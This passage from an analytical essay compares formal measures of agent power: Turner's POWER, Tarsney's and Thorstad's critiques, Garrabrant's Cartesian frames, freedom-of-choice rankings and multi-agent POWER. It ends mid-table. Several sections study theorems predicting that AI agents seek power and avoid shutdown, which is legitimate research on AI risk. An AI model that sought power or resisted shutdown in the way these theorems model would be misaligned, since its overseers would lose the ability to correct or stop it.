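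### Other people as part of the environment

POWER and the penalty both take the transition probabilities as given, and everything other people do is part of those probabilities. Suppose an agent can settle in either of two rooms, and a guard is able to lock one of them before it chooses. The guard does so with probability *p*, picking the room without regard to the agent's goal. With uniform rewards the agent's POWER is

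(1 − *p*) · 2/3 + *p* · 1/2 = 2/3 − *p*/6.

If *p* is 0, POWER is 2/3, the same as if the guard had no key. Similarly, an overseer who could switch the agent off but would never do so adds nothing to the penalty for any action.

A threat counts if the opponent would carry it out, because transition probabilities cover every action in every state, including actions the agent never takes. If the guard would lock both rooms as soon as the agent touched the door, that response lowers the value of touching the door and may lower POWER. The only options that don't affect either formula are those the opponent wouldn't use whatever the agent did.

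Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, describes a case where this assumption gives every member of a group absolute power at once. A group of friends is ordering a pizza. They all want mushrooms and green peppers, but if any one of them suggested something else, the others would go along with it. Given how the others would actually behave, each friend can bring about any order with certainty, which Tarsney calls absolute power.

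### Dependence on the distribution of goals

The dead end has the highest POWER of any state if the agent is certain to have a goal that rewards only being there. Turner and colleagues ask in what sense the dead end still has less power than a state where the agent can choose freely between two others.

They compare each distribution with all its permutations, the versions obtained by reshuffling which states get which rewards. One state has at least as much POWER as another "for most" distributions if, for every distribution, at least as many permutations give the first state more POWER as give the second more. The environment in their example has eight states, so the goal that rewards only the dead end has eight versions, each rewarding a different state. The dead end has more POWER in one version, the state with the free choice has more in two, and they tie at 0 in the other five.

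Turner and colleagues prove that this kind of majority exists whenever the larger state's options contain a copy of the smaller state's, meaning that swapping the names of some pairs of states turns every useful course of action from the smaller state into one available from the larger state. Applying this swap to any permutation of the distribution that gives the smaller state more POWER produces a permutation that gives the larger state more. The swap never turns two different permutations into the same one, so at least as many permutations favour the larger state as favour the smaller.

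*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends the counting argument to agents that don't optimise, as long as changing their goals can redirect their choices. Suppose going left leads to one outcome and going right leads to a choice of two, and the three outcomes score 10, 5 and 0 in some order. An agent that wants the highest score goes right in four of the six possible orders, and so does an agent that wants the lowest score. The argument doesn't apply to an agent that goes left whatever its goal.

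Counting permutations doesn't tell us how likely each one is. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that designers usually try to specify a good goal, though they may find it hard to pick one that doesn't reward harmful power-seeking. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) illustrates the problem by scoring helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping these scores would make him a robber, but that hardly means he could easily have become one. If we add blackmail and murder to the list, most permutations favour a crime, yet he is no more likely to commit one. Thorstad expects the same of a capable artificial agent with reasonably good training.

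This is a strong objection to using a count of permutations to predict what an agent will do. It matters less for measuring power, because power includes options the agent would never take, such as robbing someone. We can ask how well a position would serve many goals without assuming that its occupant is likely to have them.

Tarsney's main negative result is a more serious problem for the measure itself. He considers only distributions that treat all outcomes alike, so that reshuffling the scores makes no difference, and shows that they can still disagree about which of two positions is better. In his example, one position lets the agent strike out one outcome, after which a fair lottery picks among the rest. The other lets it make one outcome three times as likely as each of the others. With four outcomes, the average attainable values are as follows:

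| Goals | Strike out one outcome | Favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **One random outcome scores 0, the rest 1** | 1 | 5/6 |
| **One random outcome scores 1, the rest 0** | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| **Independent uniform scores** | 0.6 | 0.6 |

An agent easy to please wants to avoid the one bad outcome, while an agent hard to please wants the best chance of the one good outcome. Tarsney works out the first two rows for any number of outcomes. With four outcomes, the usual uniform distribution happens to make the two positions equal.

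Comparing permutations can't settle this case, because every permutation in the first row favours striking out an outcome and every permutation in the second favours the other position. Permuting the outcomes removes the effect of which ones score well, but not the effect of how many do. Turner and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply here because neither position's options contain a copy of the other's.

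Some rankings of positions hold for every distribution over goals. Tarsney represents a position by the set of probability distributions over outcomes that the agent can bring about from it. If one set contains another, its attainable value is at least as high for every goal, so no averaging is needed to compare them. If it also extends beyond the other set in every direction, its attainable value is strictly higher for every goal that isn't indifferent among all outcomes. Tarsney accepts that real choices rarely meet this condition, since most actions close off something that another would leave open. He thinks the result is most informative about agents with a chance at nearly absolute power, because being able to bring about almost anything is attractive whatever the goal.

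### Dependence on how outcomes are divided

As in the example of the painted door, listing outcomes in more detail raises the average without letting the agent do anything new. Suppose an agent can spend the afternoon in either the library or the park, which gives an average attainable value of 2/3 with independent uniform scores. The park has two benches, and the agent can sit on either. If we list the benches as separate outcomes, the average rises to 3/4. With ten benches it would be 11/12, and dividing the park more finely brings it as close to 1 as we like.

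Averaging over permutations doesn't remove the dependence on how we divide up outcomes, because permutations only reshuffle scores over the list of outcomes we start with. Suppose one agent can only go to the library and another can only go to the park, and a goal scores one outcome at 1 and all others at 0. If the park counts as one outcome, one permutation favours each agent, but if the park's two benches count as separate outcomes, permutations favour the agent in the park by two to one.

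Thorstad uses the same fact to object to the theorems about shutdown. In the environment from Turner and colleagues' example, shutdown is a single state that the agent can't leave. Thorstad replaces it with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move around in freely but can't leave. Nothing happens there except harmless internal activity, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, so the theorem implies that most permutations favour going in. If that prediction is good, designers have an easy way to make agents harmless. If a sensible agent would instead value all the states in Dreamland about equally, the number of states is a poor guide to what it would do, including in the original example.

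The second answer is more plausible, and it suggests that we can repair the average by giving similar outcomes similar scores. If the two benches always have the same score, the agent's average goes back to 2/3. If they have the same score with probability 0.9 and independent scores otherwise, the average is 0.9 · 2/3 + 0.1 · 3/4 = 0.675, so the extra detail hardly matters. But somebody has to decide which outcomes are similar when choosing the distribution, because the list of states doesn't determine this.

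The security value for a single goal avoids the problem if the goal is indifferent between the benches. Averaging security values over goals brings the problem back, and the effect depends on who picks the bench. If the agent picks, the goal-averaged security value rises from 2/3 to 3/4, as does the average attainable value. If a hostile opponent who knows the agent's goal picks, the goal-averaged security value falls to 7/12, as in the opening table. The average attainable value stays at 2/3 if the opponent's choice of bench is fixed. Listing the benches separately therefore makes the two measures differ when the opponent picks, even if nobody cares which bench the agent sits on.

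## When do removing an opponent's options and adding one's own rank agents differently?

An agent's position can improve because it gains an option or because its opponent loses one. In an option table, the first change adds a row and the second deletes a column. Garrabrant, who calls these tables Cartesian frames, counts both changes as gains in strength.

### Comparing tables with morphisms

Garrabrant compares two tables by looking for a morphism, which is a pair of translations. For a morphism from table C to table D, one translation turns each row *a* of C into a row *g*(*a*) of D. The other runs backwards and turns each column *f* of D into a column *h*(*f*) of C. For every *a* and *f*, the outcomes must match:

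outcome of *a* against *h*(*f*) in C = outcome of *g*(*a*) against *f* in D.

The agent in D can therefore copy any option from C by playing the translated row. Whatever the opponent does, the result is one that the original row could have produced in C, so Garrabrant takes a morphism from C to D to mean that D's agent is at least as strong as C's.

A 2021 paper by Garrabrant, Daniel Herrmann and Josiah Lopez-Wild describes a driver who can take a seaside road or a highway. The numbers measure how much she likes each outcome.

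| | Rain | Cloud | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Seaside** | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| **Highway** | 5 | 5 | 5 |

She then discovers a country road that is worth 6 in any weather. The new table contains both old rows, so there is a morphism from the old table to the new one that leaves every old row and column in place. Her security value rises from 5 to 6, but her best attainable value stays at 7, because the new road only helps if she can't count on sunshine. Adding options therefore doesn't always favour the optimistic measure.

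*Additive Operations on Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, 2020) describes a student who gets a C+ if she doesn't study for a test. If she studies, she may oversleep and get a bad grade. If she wakes on time, her grade depends on whether her teacher is typical or unusually demanding. The day before, she could also have guaranteed an A+ by arranging to copy another student's answers, but she decided not to. Today's table has a morphism to yesterday's, which has one more row, and another to the table she would face if she knew that the teacher was demanding, which has one fewer column.

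Garrabrant therefore counts the student as stronger in both of the other situations. But if she simply wants a high grade, learning that the teacher is demanding doesn't improve the grade she can guarantee, because she could still oversleep, and it rules out the grade a typical teacher would have given her. There is no morphism in either direction between yesterday's table and the one with the demanding teacher, so the theory does not rank them.

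Every morphism from C to D passes through an intermediate table with C's rows and D's columns. Apart from duplicate rows and columns, this table is C with some columns deleted and also D with some rows deleted. So a morphism amounts to deleting columns and then adding rows, though either step may be empty.

### The handshake

Garrabrant found a problem with reading morphisms as comparisons of strength. In his example, a default outcome occurs unless the agent and its opponent agree to something else, as in a handshake.

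| | Decline | Offer |
|---|---|---|
| **Decline** | Default | Default |
| **Offer** | Default | Deal |

He compares this with a table that has one row, one column and only the default outcome. Deleting the "offer" column from the large table leaves two identical rows that both lead to the default. This is the small table with a duplicate row, so there is a morphism from the large table to the small one. There is also a morphism from the small table to the large one, because we can start with an agent that always declines and give it the large table's other row as an extra option.

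Each agent is therefore at least as strong as the other, although only one of them could get the deal. Garrabrant concludes that his reading of "stronger" conflates two ideas. The agent in the small table is stronger because its opponent can interfere less, and the agent in the large table because it has more options.

In the large table, the agent can guarantee the default outcome by declining. It can't guarantee anything better by offering, since the opponent may decline, or by mixing the two. The security value is therefore the default outcome's score in both tables, whatever the goal, and it averages 1/2 when scores are independent and uniform. The best attainable value averages 1/2 in the small table and 2/3 in the large one, where a helpful opponent lets the agent have whichever outcome it prefers.

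The attainable value lies between these figures and depends on the opponent. Suppose the opponent offers with probability *q* regardless of the agent's goal. An agent that prefers the deal will offer too, and one that prefers the default will decline. On average, the agent attains 1/2 + *q*/6.

The conflation comes from a symmetry in the definition. Swapping the rows and columns of both tables, so that the agent and the opponent change places, turns a morphism from C to D into a morphism from D to C. So whenever D's agent counts as at least as strong as C's, C's opponent counts as at least as strong as D's. This is appropriate in games where one side's gain is the other's loss, which Garrabrant uses to justify his reading. In the handshake, however, the agent may benefit from the opponent's ability to offer, so removing that ability can leave the agent worse off.

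### What each change does to each measure

If the agent gains a row and the opponent behaves as before, the agent can ignore the new row and keep the same guarantee and the same expected score against the opponent's actual behaviour. The highest score in the table can't fall either, since every old entry is still there. Adding a row therefore never lowers any of the three measures, though an option can hurt its owner if other players react to it.

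Deleting a column can't lower the security value, because for any mixture of rows, the worst expected score over the remaining columns is at least as high as the worst over all the columns. Deleting a column also can't raise the best attainable value, because it adds no new entries. It can lower that value if the highest entry was in the deleted column.

Deleting a column the opponent never used leaves the attainable value unchanged, because that column had no weight in the expected scores. If the opponent did use the column, the effect depends on what it plays instead. Suppose it plays the remaining columns in their old proportions. In the opening table, the agent attains 5.5 when left and right are equally likely. Deleting the right column raises this to 10, and deleting the left column lowers it to 5.

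| Change | Security value | Attainable value | Best attainable value |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Add a row** | Same or higher | Same or higher | Same or higher |
| **Delete a column the opponent never uses** | Same or higher | Same | Same or lower |
| **Delete a column the opponent sometimes uses** | Same or higher | Can go either way | Same or lower |

These results hold for each goal separately, so they also hold for averages over goals.

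The same pattern appears when we combine tables. Garrabrant defines a sum of two tables, in which the agent chooses which one to play, and a product, in which the opponent chooses and the agent sees the choice. In his example of a sum, a chess player can either make a move or put her plate on the board and have lunch. For a given goal, the sum's security value is the higher of the two tables' security values, and the product's is the lower. The best attainable value of both the sum and the product is the higher of the two tables' best attainable values, because a helpful opponent would pick the table with the better outcome. Garrabrant describes the sum's agent as the weakest that is stronger than both original agents, and the product's agent as the strongest that is weaker than both. His description of the product fits the security value but not the best attainable value.

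### Six options and an opponent who can interfere

Each change so far has acted on a single table. The worst-case and average-case measures can rank two agents in opposite orders when one no longer faces an opponent who interferes and the other has gained an option.

Suppose an agent has six options, each leading to a different outcome. An opponent can either do nothing or force a seventh outcome, whatever the agent has chosen. The outcomes' scores are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

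If the opponent doesn't interfere, the agent gets the best of six draws, which averages 6/7. A hostile opponent who knows the goal will interfere whenever the forced outcome is worse for the agent than its favourite option, so the agent's security value is the lower of those two scores. Randomising doesn't help, because no mixture beats the favourite option when the opponent doesn't interfere, and every mixture gives the forced outcome when the opponent interferes.

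To average this over goals, let the agent have *n* options. The favourite option scores above *t* with probability 1 − *t*^*n*, and the forced outcome does so with probability 1 − *t*. Both score above *t* with probability (1 − *t*^*n*)(1 − *t*). Integrating this from 0 to 1 gives the goal-averaged security value:

1/2 − 1/((*n* + 1)(*n* + 2)).

With six options, this is 1/2 − 1/56 = 27/56.

One way to improve the agent's position is to remove the opponent's ability to interfere. Another is to give the agent a seventh option that leads to a new outcome. The table below also includes an agent that has only two options but faces no interference.

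| Agent | Goal-averaged security value | Average attainable value if the opponent stands aside | Goal-averaged best attainable value |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Six options, with interference** | 27/56 ≈ 0.482 | 6/7 ≈ 0.857 | 7/8 = 0.875 |
| **Six options, no interference** | 6/7 ≈ 0.857 | 6/7 ≈ 0.857 | 6/7 ≈ 0.857 |
| **Seven options, with interference** | 35/72 ≈ 0.486 | 7/8 = 0.875 | 8/9 ≈ 0.889 |
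| **Two options, no interference** | 2/3 ≈ 0.667 | 2/3 ≈ 0.667 | 2/3 ≈ 0.667 |

The undisturbed agent with six options has a much higher security value than the agent with seven, but a slightly lower attainable value. Removing the interference raises the original agent's security value by 3/8, while adding the seventh option raises it by only 1/252. If the opponent stands aside anyway, removing the interference doesn't change the attainable value, while adding the seventh option raises it by 1/56. Removing the interference even lowers the best attainable value, because a helpful opponent would have forced the seventh outcome for an agent that liked it best.

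These are averages, and the comparison varies between goals. The undisturbed agent with six options has the higher security value on 6/7 of goals and ties with the agent with seven options on another 3/28. On the remaining 1/28, the agent with seven options has the higher security value, because both the new option and the forced outcome score above all six old options. The agent with seven options can attain more on the 1/7 of goals for which its new option scores highest among its options, and the two agents can attain the same on all other goals.

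#### How likely does interference have to be?

The order under the attainable value depends on how often the opponent interferes. Suppose it does so with probability *p*, without regard to the agent's goal. Whether the agent sees the interference coming makes no difference, since none of its options avoids it. With seven options, the agent attains

(1 − *p*) · 7/8 + *p* · 1/2 = 7/8 − 3*p*/8

on average. This equals 6/7 when *p* is 1/21. If interference is any more likely than that, the undisturbed agent with six options comes out ahead on both measures.

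The threshold is slightly lower if the interference depends on the agent's goal. Suppose that with probability *p* the agent faces a hostile opponent who knows its goal and interferes only when doing so hurts the agent. The order then changes at *p* = 9/196 (about 0.046) instead of 1/21 (about 0.048).

For an agent that starts with *n* options, the same calculation with goal-independent interference gives a threshold of 2/(*n*(*n* + 1)), which is 1/3 for two options and 1/55 for ten. An agent with many options gains little from one more, so removing even a small risk of interference can help it more. However many options we add to the original six, the average stays below 1 when the opponent does not interfere and at 1/2 when it does. If the probability of interference is 2/7 or more, removing it is therefore worth more than any number of extra options.

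Security value and attainable value also rank the original agent and the undisturbed agent with two options differently. The goal-averaged security value is higher for the agent with two options (2/3 compared with 27/56), but the attainable value is higher for the original agent until the probability of interference reaches 8/15. Even an undisturbed agent with a single option has a higher goal-averaged security value than the original agent (1/2 compared with 27/56), although the original agent attains more unless the opponent is certain to interfere.

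#### Different goals and milder interference

The threshold of 1/21 depends on the uniform distribution of scores, and it changes under Tarsney's contrast between agents that are easy and hard to please. The seven options and the forced outcome give eight outcomes in all. For an agent that is easy to please, suppose one of these, picked at random, scores 0 and the rest score 1. Six undisturbed options always include one that scores 1, so a seventh adds nothing, and any chance of interference makes the agent with seven options worse off. For an agent that is hard to please, suppose instead that one random outcome scores 1 and the rest score 0. The agent with six undisturbed options then attains 6/8 on average and the agent with seven attains (7 − 6*p*)/8, so the agent with seven ranks higher only if *p* is below 1/6.

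The kind of interference matters even more. Suppose the opponent can only remove one option before the agent chooses, like the blocker that moved first in the earlier example. If the opponent knows the goal, it removes the best option and the agent gets its second-best. The second-highest of *n* uniform draws averages (*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1), so the goal-averaged security value is 5/7 with six options and 3/4 with seven. With 13 options it is 6/7, as high as with six undisturbed options. Extra options can therefore make up for this interference, but when the opponent could override every choice, no number of them could raise the goal-averaged security value to 1/2.

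If the opponent removes an option without regard to the agent's goal, an agent with seven options still has six left and averages 6/7. However likely the opponent is to act, this agent does at least as well on average as an undisturbed agent with six options. The security value still ranks the undisturbed agent higher, 6/7 to 3/4. The two measures disagree here only because the security value is calculated for an opponent that knows the agent's goal.

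### When the rankings can't conflict

If there is a morphism from C to D, then D's security value is at least as high as C's for every goal, even if the agent can randomise. C's agent has a mixture of rows that gives it its best guarantee. D's agent can translate each of these rows into a row of D and play it with the same probability. Against any column *f* of D, the translated mixture has the same expected score as the original has against *h*(*f*) in C. That score is at least C's security value, so D's agent can guarantee at least as much.

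Ensurable sets don't provide this assurance. In matching pennies, removing the tails row leaves the ensurable sets unchanged but lowers what an agent can guarantee by tossing a coin. Morphisms distinguish the two games, since there is one from the table with only the heads row to the full game but none in the other direction. A morphism in that direction would have to translate both rows into "heads", which requires a column of the full game where both rows have the same outcome, and no such column exists.

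A morphism isn't necessary for equal security values, though. For every goal, Ann has the same security value in both of van Benthem and colleagues' games. There is a morphism from the game where she moves first to the one where she sees Bob's move and so has more strategies, but there is no morphism back. The extra strategies matter if Bob moves by tossing a coin. With uniform scores, Ann then attains 2/3 on average when she sees his move and 31/48 when she doesn't.

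A morphism alone implies nothing about the best attainable value, which can fall when a column disappears and rise when a row appears. But if the opponents behave in corresponding ways, so that D's opponent plays *f* and C's opponent plays *h*(*f*), then D's agent can match anything C's agent attains. The same is true if the opponents randomise with corresponding probabilities. In such cases, the security value and the attainable value can't rank the two agents in strictly opposite orders. For example, removing the opponent's unused ability to interfere may raise the security value but leaves the attainable value unchanged.

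The two improved agents with six and seven options don't meet this condition because no morphism connects them in either direction. The undisturbed agent can make any of its six outcomes certain, which the agent with seven options can't do for any of its own. The undisturbed agent can't reproduce the outcome of the seventh option.

Basteck and Lojkine (2025), in *Power and freedom in mechanisms*, prove a result that rules out conflicts in another setting. They study rules that turn people's reported preferences into an outcome, such as a procedure for assigning rooms, and consider only strategy-proof ones, under which nobody can gain by misreporting. A person's menu is the set of results she could get by changing her own report while everyone else's stay the same. If three people pick from three objects in a fixed order, the first person's menu contains all three objects, the second's contains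 the two that are left, and the third's contains one.

According to their result, a person's menu under one rule contains her menu under another, for every combination of other people's reports, exactly when she is at least as well off under the first rule for every combination of preferences. A menu that contains the other leaves her at least as well off because a strategy-proof rule always gives her the best item on her menu. For the converse, suppose the first rule's menu lacks an item that the second rule's menu includes. If she likes that item best, she does worse under the first rule. The proof assumes that any item could be somebody's favourite.

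If one rule gives a person larger menus in this sense than another, it scores at least as high on all three measures. Her best result is at least as good for each combination of reports, so the same holds for the worst combination, the actual one and the most helpful one.

Strategy-proofness matters here because the rule in effect chooses for the agent after seeing everyone else's reports. An agent that must commit first can do worse with a larger menu. In matching pennies, an agent that knew its opponent's column could get either "match" or "differ", so its menu is larger than that of an agent that always gets "match". If only "match" scores 1, the agent with the larger menu can guarantee only 1/2, while the other guarantees 1.

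### Rankings of game forms by freedom of choice

Economists who study freedom of choice call an option table a game form. When they rank game forms, they state which principles lead to a guaranteed measure and which to an attainable one. Bervoets derives one ranking by the best attainable outcome and another by the best guaranteed outcome, each from a short list of conditions. He excludes randomising.

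Two conditions are common to both rankings. If nobody has any choice, the ranking of situations must follow the person's preference between their outcomes. And if a new option would on its own leave the person worse off than the options they already have, adding it makes no difference. The rankings differ in how they treat other people's options:

- **Best attainable outcome.** Giving others more options never reduces a person's freedom. But suppose the person would be worse off than now if a neighbour could only do *x*. Then giving the neighbour *x* as an extra option doesn't increase the person's freedom.
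- **Best guaranteed outcome.** Giving others more options never increases a person's freedom. But suppose the person would be better off than now if a neighbour could only do *x*. Then giving the neighbour *x* as an extra option doesn't reduce the person's freedom.

The final condition for the guaranteed outcome is too strong as Bervoets states it in the 2006 version. Suppose a person can choose *a* or *b*. If the neighbour can only do *c*, *a* scores 5 and *b* scores 1, so the person can guarantee 5. If the neighbour can only do *x*, *a* scores 0 and *b* scores 10, so the person can guarantee 10. But if the neighbour can do either, the person can guarantee only 1. Adding *x* reduces the guarantee, even though *x* alone would have raised it. The condition holds when the person has a single option, and Bervoets's characterisation works if we require the condition only in that case.

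Bervoets illustrates the conflict between the rankings with two restaurants, one that doesn't allow smoking and one that has a smoking area. A non-smoker is happiest when the other guest can smoke a little, less happy if nobody smokes, and least happy if the other guest smokes heavily. The non-smoker's best attainable outcome is therefore better at the restaurant with the smoking area, but their best guaranteed outcome is better at the one that doesn't allow smoking.

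Bervoets considers the guarantee a more acceptable measure of freedom than the attainable outcome, but he criticises both. Each rates a whole situation by a single outcome and treats other people's options as either always good or always bad. Freedom of speech fits neither view, since others may use it to share ideas or to insult. He suggests looking for rankings that add up values over all the outcomes, so that other people's options could count as good or bad.

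Bervoets (2007), in *Freedom of Choice as Control over Outcomes*, leaves out preferences and measures how well a person can predict the result. He counts the different outcomes each option could lead to and judges the table by the option with the fewest. Two of his conditions are that a single certain outcome gives more control than two possible ones, and that a new option for the opponent changes nothing if it produces no new outcome.

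In the example with six options, every option could lead to its own outcome or to the forced one, so the count is two. Adding a seventh option leaves it at two, while removing the interference reduces it to one. This ranking therefore places removing the interference above adding an option, as the security value does. It also ranks an agent with one certain outcome the same as an agent that can choose freely among six. Bervoets acknowledges this weakness and explains that the ranking measures predictability, which is only one part of freedom.

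*A new approach to procedural freedom in game forms* keeps more information by using two sets, the outcomes a person can actively bring about and those the person can actively exclude. On a straightforward reading, the agent with six options and an interfering opponent can't bring about any particular outcome for certain. It can exclude any of its own six outcomes by choosing a different one, but it can't exclude the forced outcome. Adding a seventh option only adds to what the agent can exclude, while removing the interference lets it bring about any of its six outcomes.

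Other rankings take account of how people actually behave. Basteck and Lojkine count the items on a person's menu and, when other people's preferences are uncertain, take the expected number. In a yes-or-no vote, that number is 1 plus the probability that the person's vote decides the result. So if three people vote by majority and the other two each toss a coin, the expected number of items on the third person's menu is 1.5.

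With seven options and a probability *p* of interference, the expected menu has 7 − 6*p* items. An undisturbed agent with six options ranks higher once *p* exceeds 1/6, the same threshold as for the agent that is hard to please. The thresholds match because, in Basteck and Lojkine's theory, the expected number of items is proportional to the probability of getting the favourite outcome if every ordering of the outcomes is equally likely to be the person's preference. Counting items therefore gives no credit for a good second choice, so the agent with seven options stays ahead at higher probabilities of interference than it does under the average of uniform scores.

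Rommeswinkel's *Measuring Freedom in Games* derives a measure from conditions on how a policymaker should rank game forms together with information about how people play them. The measure adds the expected value of the results to a measure of freedom, which is the mutual information between people's strategies and their outcomes, or how much knowing someone's strategy reduces uncertainty about the outcome. If an agent uses its *n* options equally often and the opponent interferes with probability *p*, the mutual information is (1 − *p*) · log₂ *n* bits. An undisturbed agent with six options therefore has more freedom than an agent with seven options whose opponent interferes with probability above about 0.08.

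## What changes when the other players respond?

Gaining an option never lowers an agent's attainable value if the opponent behaves as before. But an opponent with its own aims may change its behaviour once it knows what the agent can do, and the agent may end up worse off than before.

A player's best response is a strategy that gives it the highest expected score against what the others are doing. In a Nash equilibrium, every player's strategy is a best response to the others' strategies, so nobody could gain by changing strategy alone. Matching pennies has one equilibrium, in which both players toss fair coins. If one player shows heads more often than tails, the other can gain by always making the choice that wins against heads, and the first player then has a reason to switch.

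Players often don't know each other's goals. In a Bayesian game, chance gives each player a type, which can stand for its goal. All players know the probability distribution of types, but each sees only its own type before acting. They act at the same time, and a player's score depends on its own type and everybody's actions. A strategy specifies an action, or a random choice among actions, for each of the player's possible types. In equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to the others' strategies for every type the player might have.

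### POWER with several players

Stavrianos, working with Turner, used Bayesian games to extend POWER beyond a single agent. If σ is the list of all players' strategies, the POWER of player *i* is

POWER(*i*, σ) = E[ max over *a* of *f*ᵢ(*t*, *a*, σ₋ᵢ) ].

Here *f*ᵢ is the expected score of player *i* when it has type *t* and takes action *a*, while the others follow their strategies σ₋ᵢ. The formula uses the player's best action for each goal, and E averages the results over the goals the player might have. The player's own strategy doesn't appear in the formula, so a bad player has as much POWER as a good one facing the same opponents.

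Turner first considered defining power as the ability to get one's way against the best efforts of everyone else, which would be the goal-averaged security value. He explains why he dropped this definition in a comment on *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games* (midco and TurnTrout, 2021), the version of the work that he and Stavrianos posted under their usernames on the forum LessWrong. In a Markov decision process, an agent's situation is the state it is in. Turner came to think that the counterpart in a game is what the other players are actually doing, rather than the worst they could do.

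### The constant-sum theorem

A game is constant-sum if the players' scores add up to the same number *c* whatever their types and actions. Stavrianos proves that in such a game the players' POWER adds up to at least *c*, and that the total equals *c* exactly when their strategies form an equilibrium.

The proof starts from the fact that, for any type, a player's best action scores at least as much as the average of the actions it actually takes. Averaged over types, this means each player's POWER is at least its actual expected score. These expected scores add up to *c*, so total POWER is at least *c*. Total POWER equals *c* only if no player could gain by acting differently for any of its types, which is the definition of equilibrium.

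Total POWER therefore exceeds *c* by the sum of the gains the players are passing up. In matching pennies, the first player wins if the coins match. The winner scores +1 and the loser −1, so *c* is 0. The table gives each player's POWER for four pairs of strategies.

| First player shows heads | Second player shows heads | First player's POWER | Second player's POWER | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
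| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 70% | 50% | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 70% | 70% | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 70% | Never | 1 | 0.4 | 1.4 |

If the first player shows heads 70% of the time, the second could always show tails, winning 70% of rounds and losing 30%, for an average of 0.4. The second player's POWER is therefore 0.4, even while it tosses a fair coin and averages 0. The first player's POWER against a fair coin is 0, since nothing it does changes its average.

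Stavrianos takes the theorem to suggest that POWER becomes scarcer as agents get smarter and take the opportunities open to them. That doesn't hold for every improvement. Suppose the second player in the second row notices the bias towards heads and starts always showing tails, as in the last row. Its average score rises from 0 to 0.4, but total POWER rises from 0.4 to 1.4, because a player that always shows tails is easy to beat. The theorem compares equilibrium with play outside equilibrium, and players who improve one at a time may move further from equilibrium before they reach it, if they reach it at all.

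Stavrianos notes in a separate post, *Analyzing Multiplayer Games using IMPACT*, that a player's POWER at equilibrium equals the score it expects. POWER therefore measures how well a player can do, not how much influence it has. In one example, everyone shows a coin and everyone wins if the number of heads is odd. If all players toss their coins, each wins half the time, and no player can change that by choosing a side instead. With a win scored as 1, each player has a POWER of 1/2 but no influence on the result.

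Stavrianos suspects that when players share a goal, total POWER is as high as if each player had the others' full help. In the coin game, this depends on whether the players coordinate. If they agree that one will show heads and the rest tails, each has a POWER of 1. But tossing coins is also an equilibrium, since nobody can gain by changing strategy alone, and it gives each player a POWER of only 1/2.

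### When equilibrium gives the security value

The worst-case and average-case measures coincide in two-player zero-sum games (constant-sum games with *c* = 0) if both players know each other's goals. The course notes *Game Theory (Part 17)* prove that each player's equilibrium strategy in these games is also a maximin strategy, so it guarantees that player's security value.

Suppose the first player scores *w* in an equilibrium of a zero-sum game. The second player's strategy is a best response, so it holds the first player's score as low as possible. The first player's strategy therefore guarantees *w*. No other strategy guarantees more, because none scores above *w* against the second player's equilibrium strategy. So *w* is the first player's security value, and it is also that player's POWER, because the first player is playing a best response too. Against weaker play, POWER can be higher.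 In matching pennies, the second player's security value is 0, but its POWER against an opponent who shows heads 70% of the time is 0.4.

By the same reasoning, the second player's POWER against a strategy in these games is also the most the first player can lose by using it. Showing heads 70% of the time guarantees the first player only −0.4, so the second player's POWER is 0.4. A player can lower an opponent's POWER only by choosing a strategy with a better guarantee, which a strategy that scores better against the opponent's current play may not have. Littman in effect estimated the opponent's POWER against each of his soccer programs by freezing the program's policy and training a challenger against it.

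The two measures differ again if the opponent doesn't know the agent's goal. In the opening table with random scores, the agent's equilibrium POWER against a hostile opponent who lacks this knowledge is 31/48, as calculated earlier. This is higher than the goal-averaged security value of 7/12.

They can also differ with more than two players, even if all goals are known. Suppose three players share one point, and each names another as a partner. If two name each other, they get 1/2 each and the third gets nothing. Otherwise all three get 1/3. Every player's security value is 0, since the other two can always name each other. In an equilibrium where two players name each other, their POWER is 1/2 each and the third player's is 0. Each pair has such an equilibrium, so the theorem fixes the total POWER but not which players have it.

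*Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (MacQueen and Wright, 2023) discusses how this difference matters in practice. Programs often learn a game by playing against copies of themselves, then face opponents who behave quite differently. Training that reaches an equilibrium comes with a guarantee against such opponents in two-player constant-sum games, but not in general when there are more players.

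Adding up POWER also requires a common scale. The essay *zero sum is a misnomer* points out that players' scores aren't comparable without further assumptions. If we double all of one player's scores in matching pennies, neither player has reason to act differently, but the game is no longer constant-sum. The theorem therefore applies only after we choose how to weigh one player's score against another's.

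### Is the theorem obvious?

The LessWrong commenter adamShimi found the result underwhelming and didn't see what the formal version added, since better play by one side in a constant-sum game obviously leaves the others less room to get what they want. Turner replied that he hadn't believed the theorem at first, because he had expected total POWER to be constant whatever the players did. He also valued having a proof that used the same notion of power as the single-agent results.

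After this exchange, adamShimi was somewhat more interested and admitted having missed why the total can exceed the constant. But another of the commenter's points still stands. The definition takes the other players' strategies as given, so anyone applying it has to find out what they are, whereas the security value requires only the option table.

The proof is short, but the intuition that adamShimi called obvious is not always reliable. In the last row of the matching pennies table, one player scores better than before, yet the other player's POWER also goes up.

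Daniel Kokotajlo objected instead that total POWER is higher when everyone plays worse. He suggested defining "useful power" as a player's share of the total. Turner thought this would be misleading and that our intuitions about power are wrong here, but Kokotajlo wasn't persuaded.

The game of naming partners helps explain the high totals. Suppose the first player names the second, the second names the third and the third names the first. Each gets 1/3 but could get 1/2 by naming the player who named it. Total POWER is 3/2, although there is only one point to share, because each player can get 1/2 only if the other two don't change their choices.

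Kokotajlo's shares have their own problem, which is that they depend on where we set zero on the payoff scale. When the first player shows heads 70% of the time and the second tosses a fair coin, the second has all of the total POWER. If a win instead scores 1 and a loss 0, the first player has 0.5 and the second has 0.7, so the second player's share is only 58%, even though the game is the same.

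### How an extra option can hurt its owner

In a constant-sum game between two players with known goals, an extra option can't lower a player's equilibrium score, because that score is the security value, but in other games it can. Suppose a lender decides whether to lend cautiously or generously to a borrower who can repay in full (row T) and may also be able to default (row B). The table gives the borrower's score and then the lender's.

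| | Cautious | Generous |
|---|---|---|
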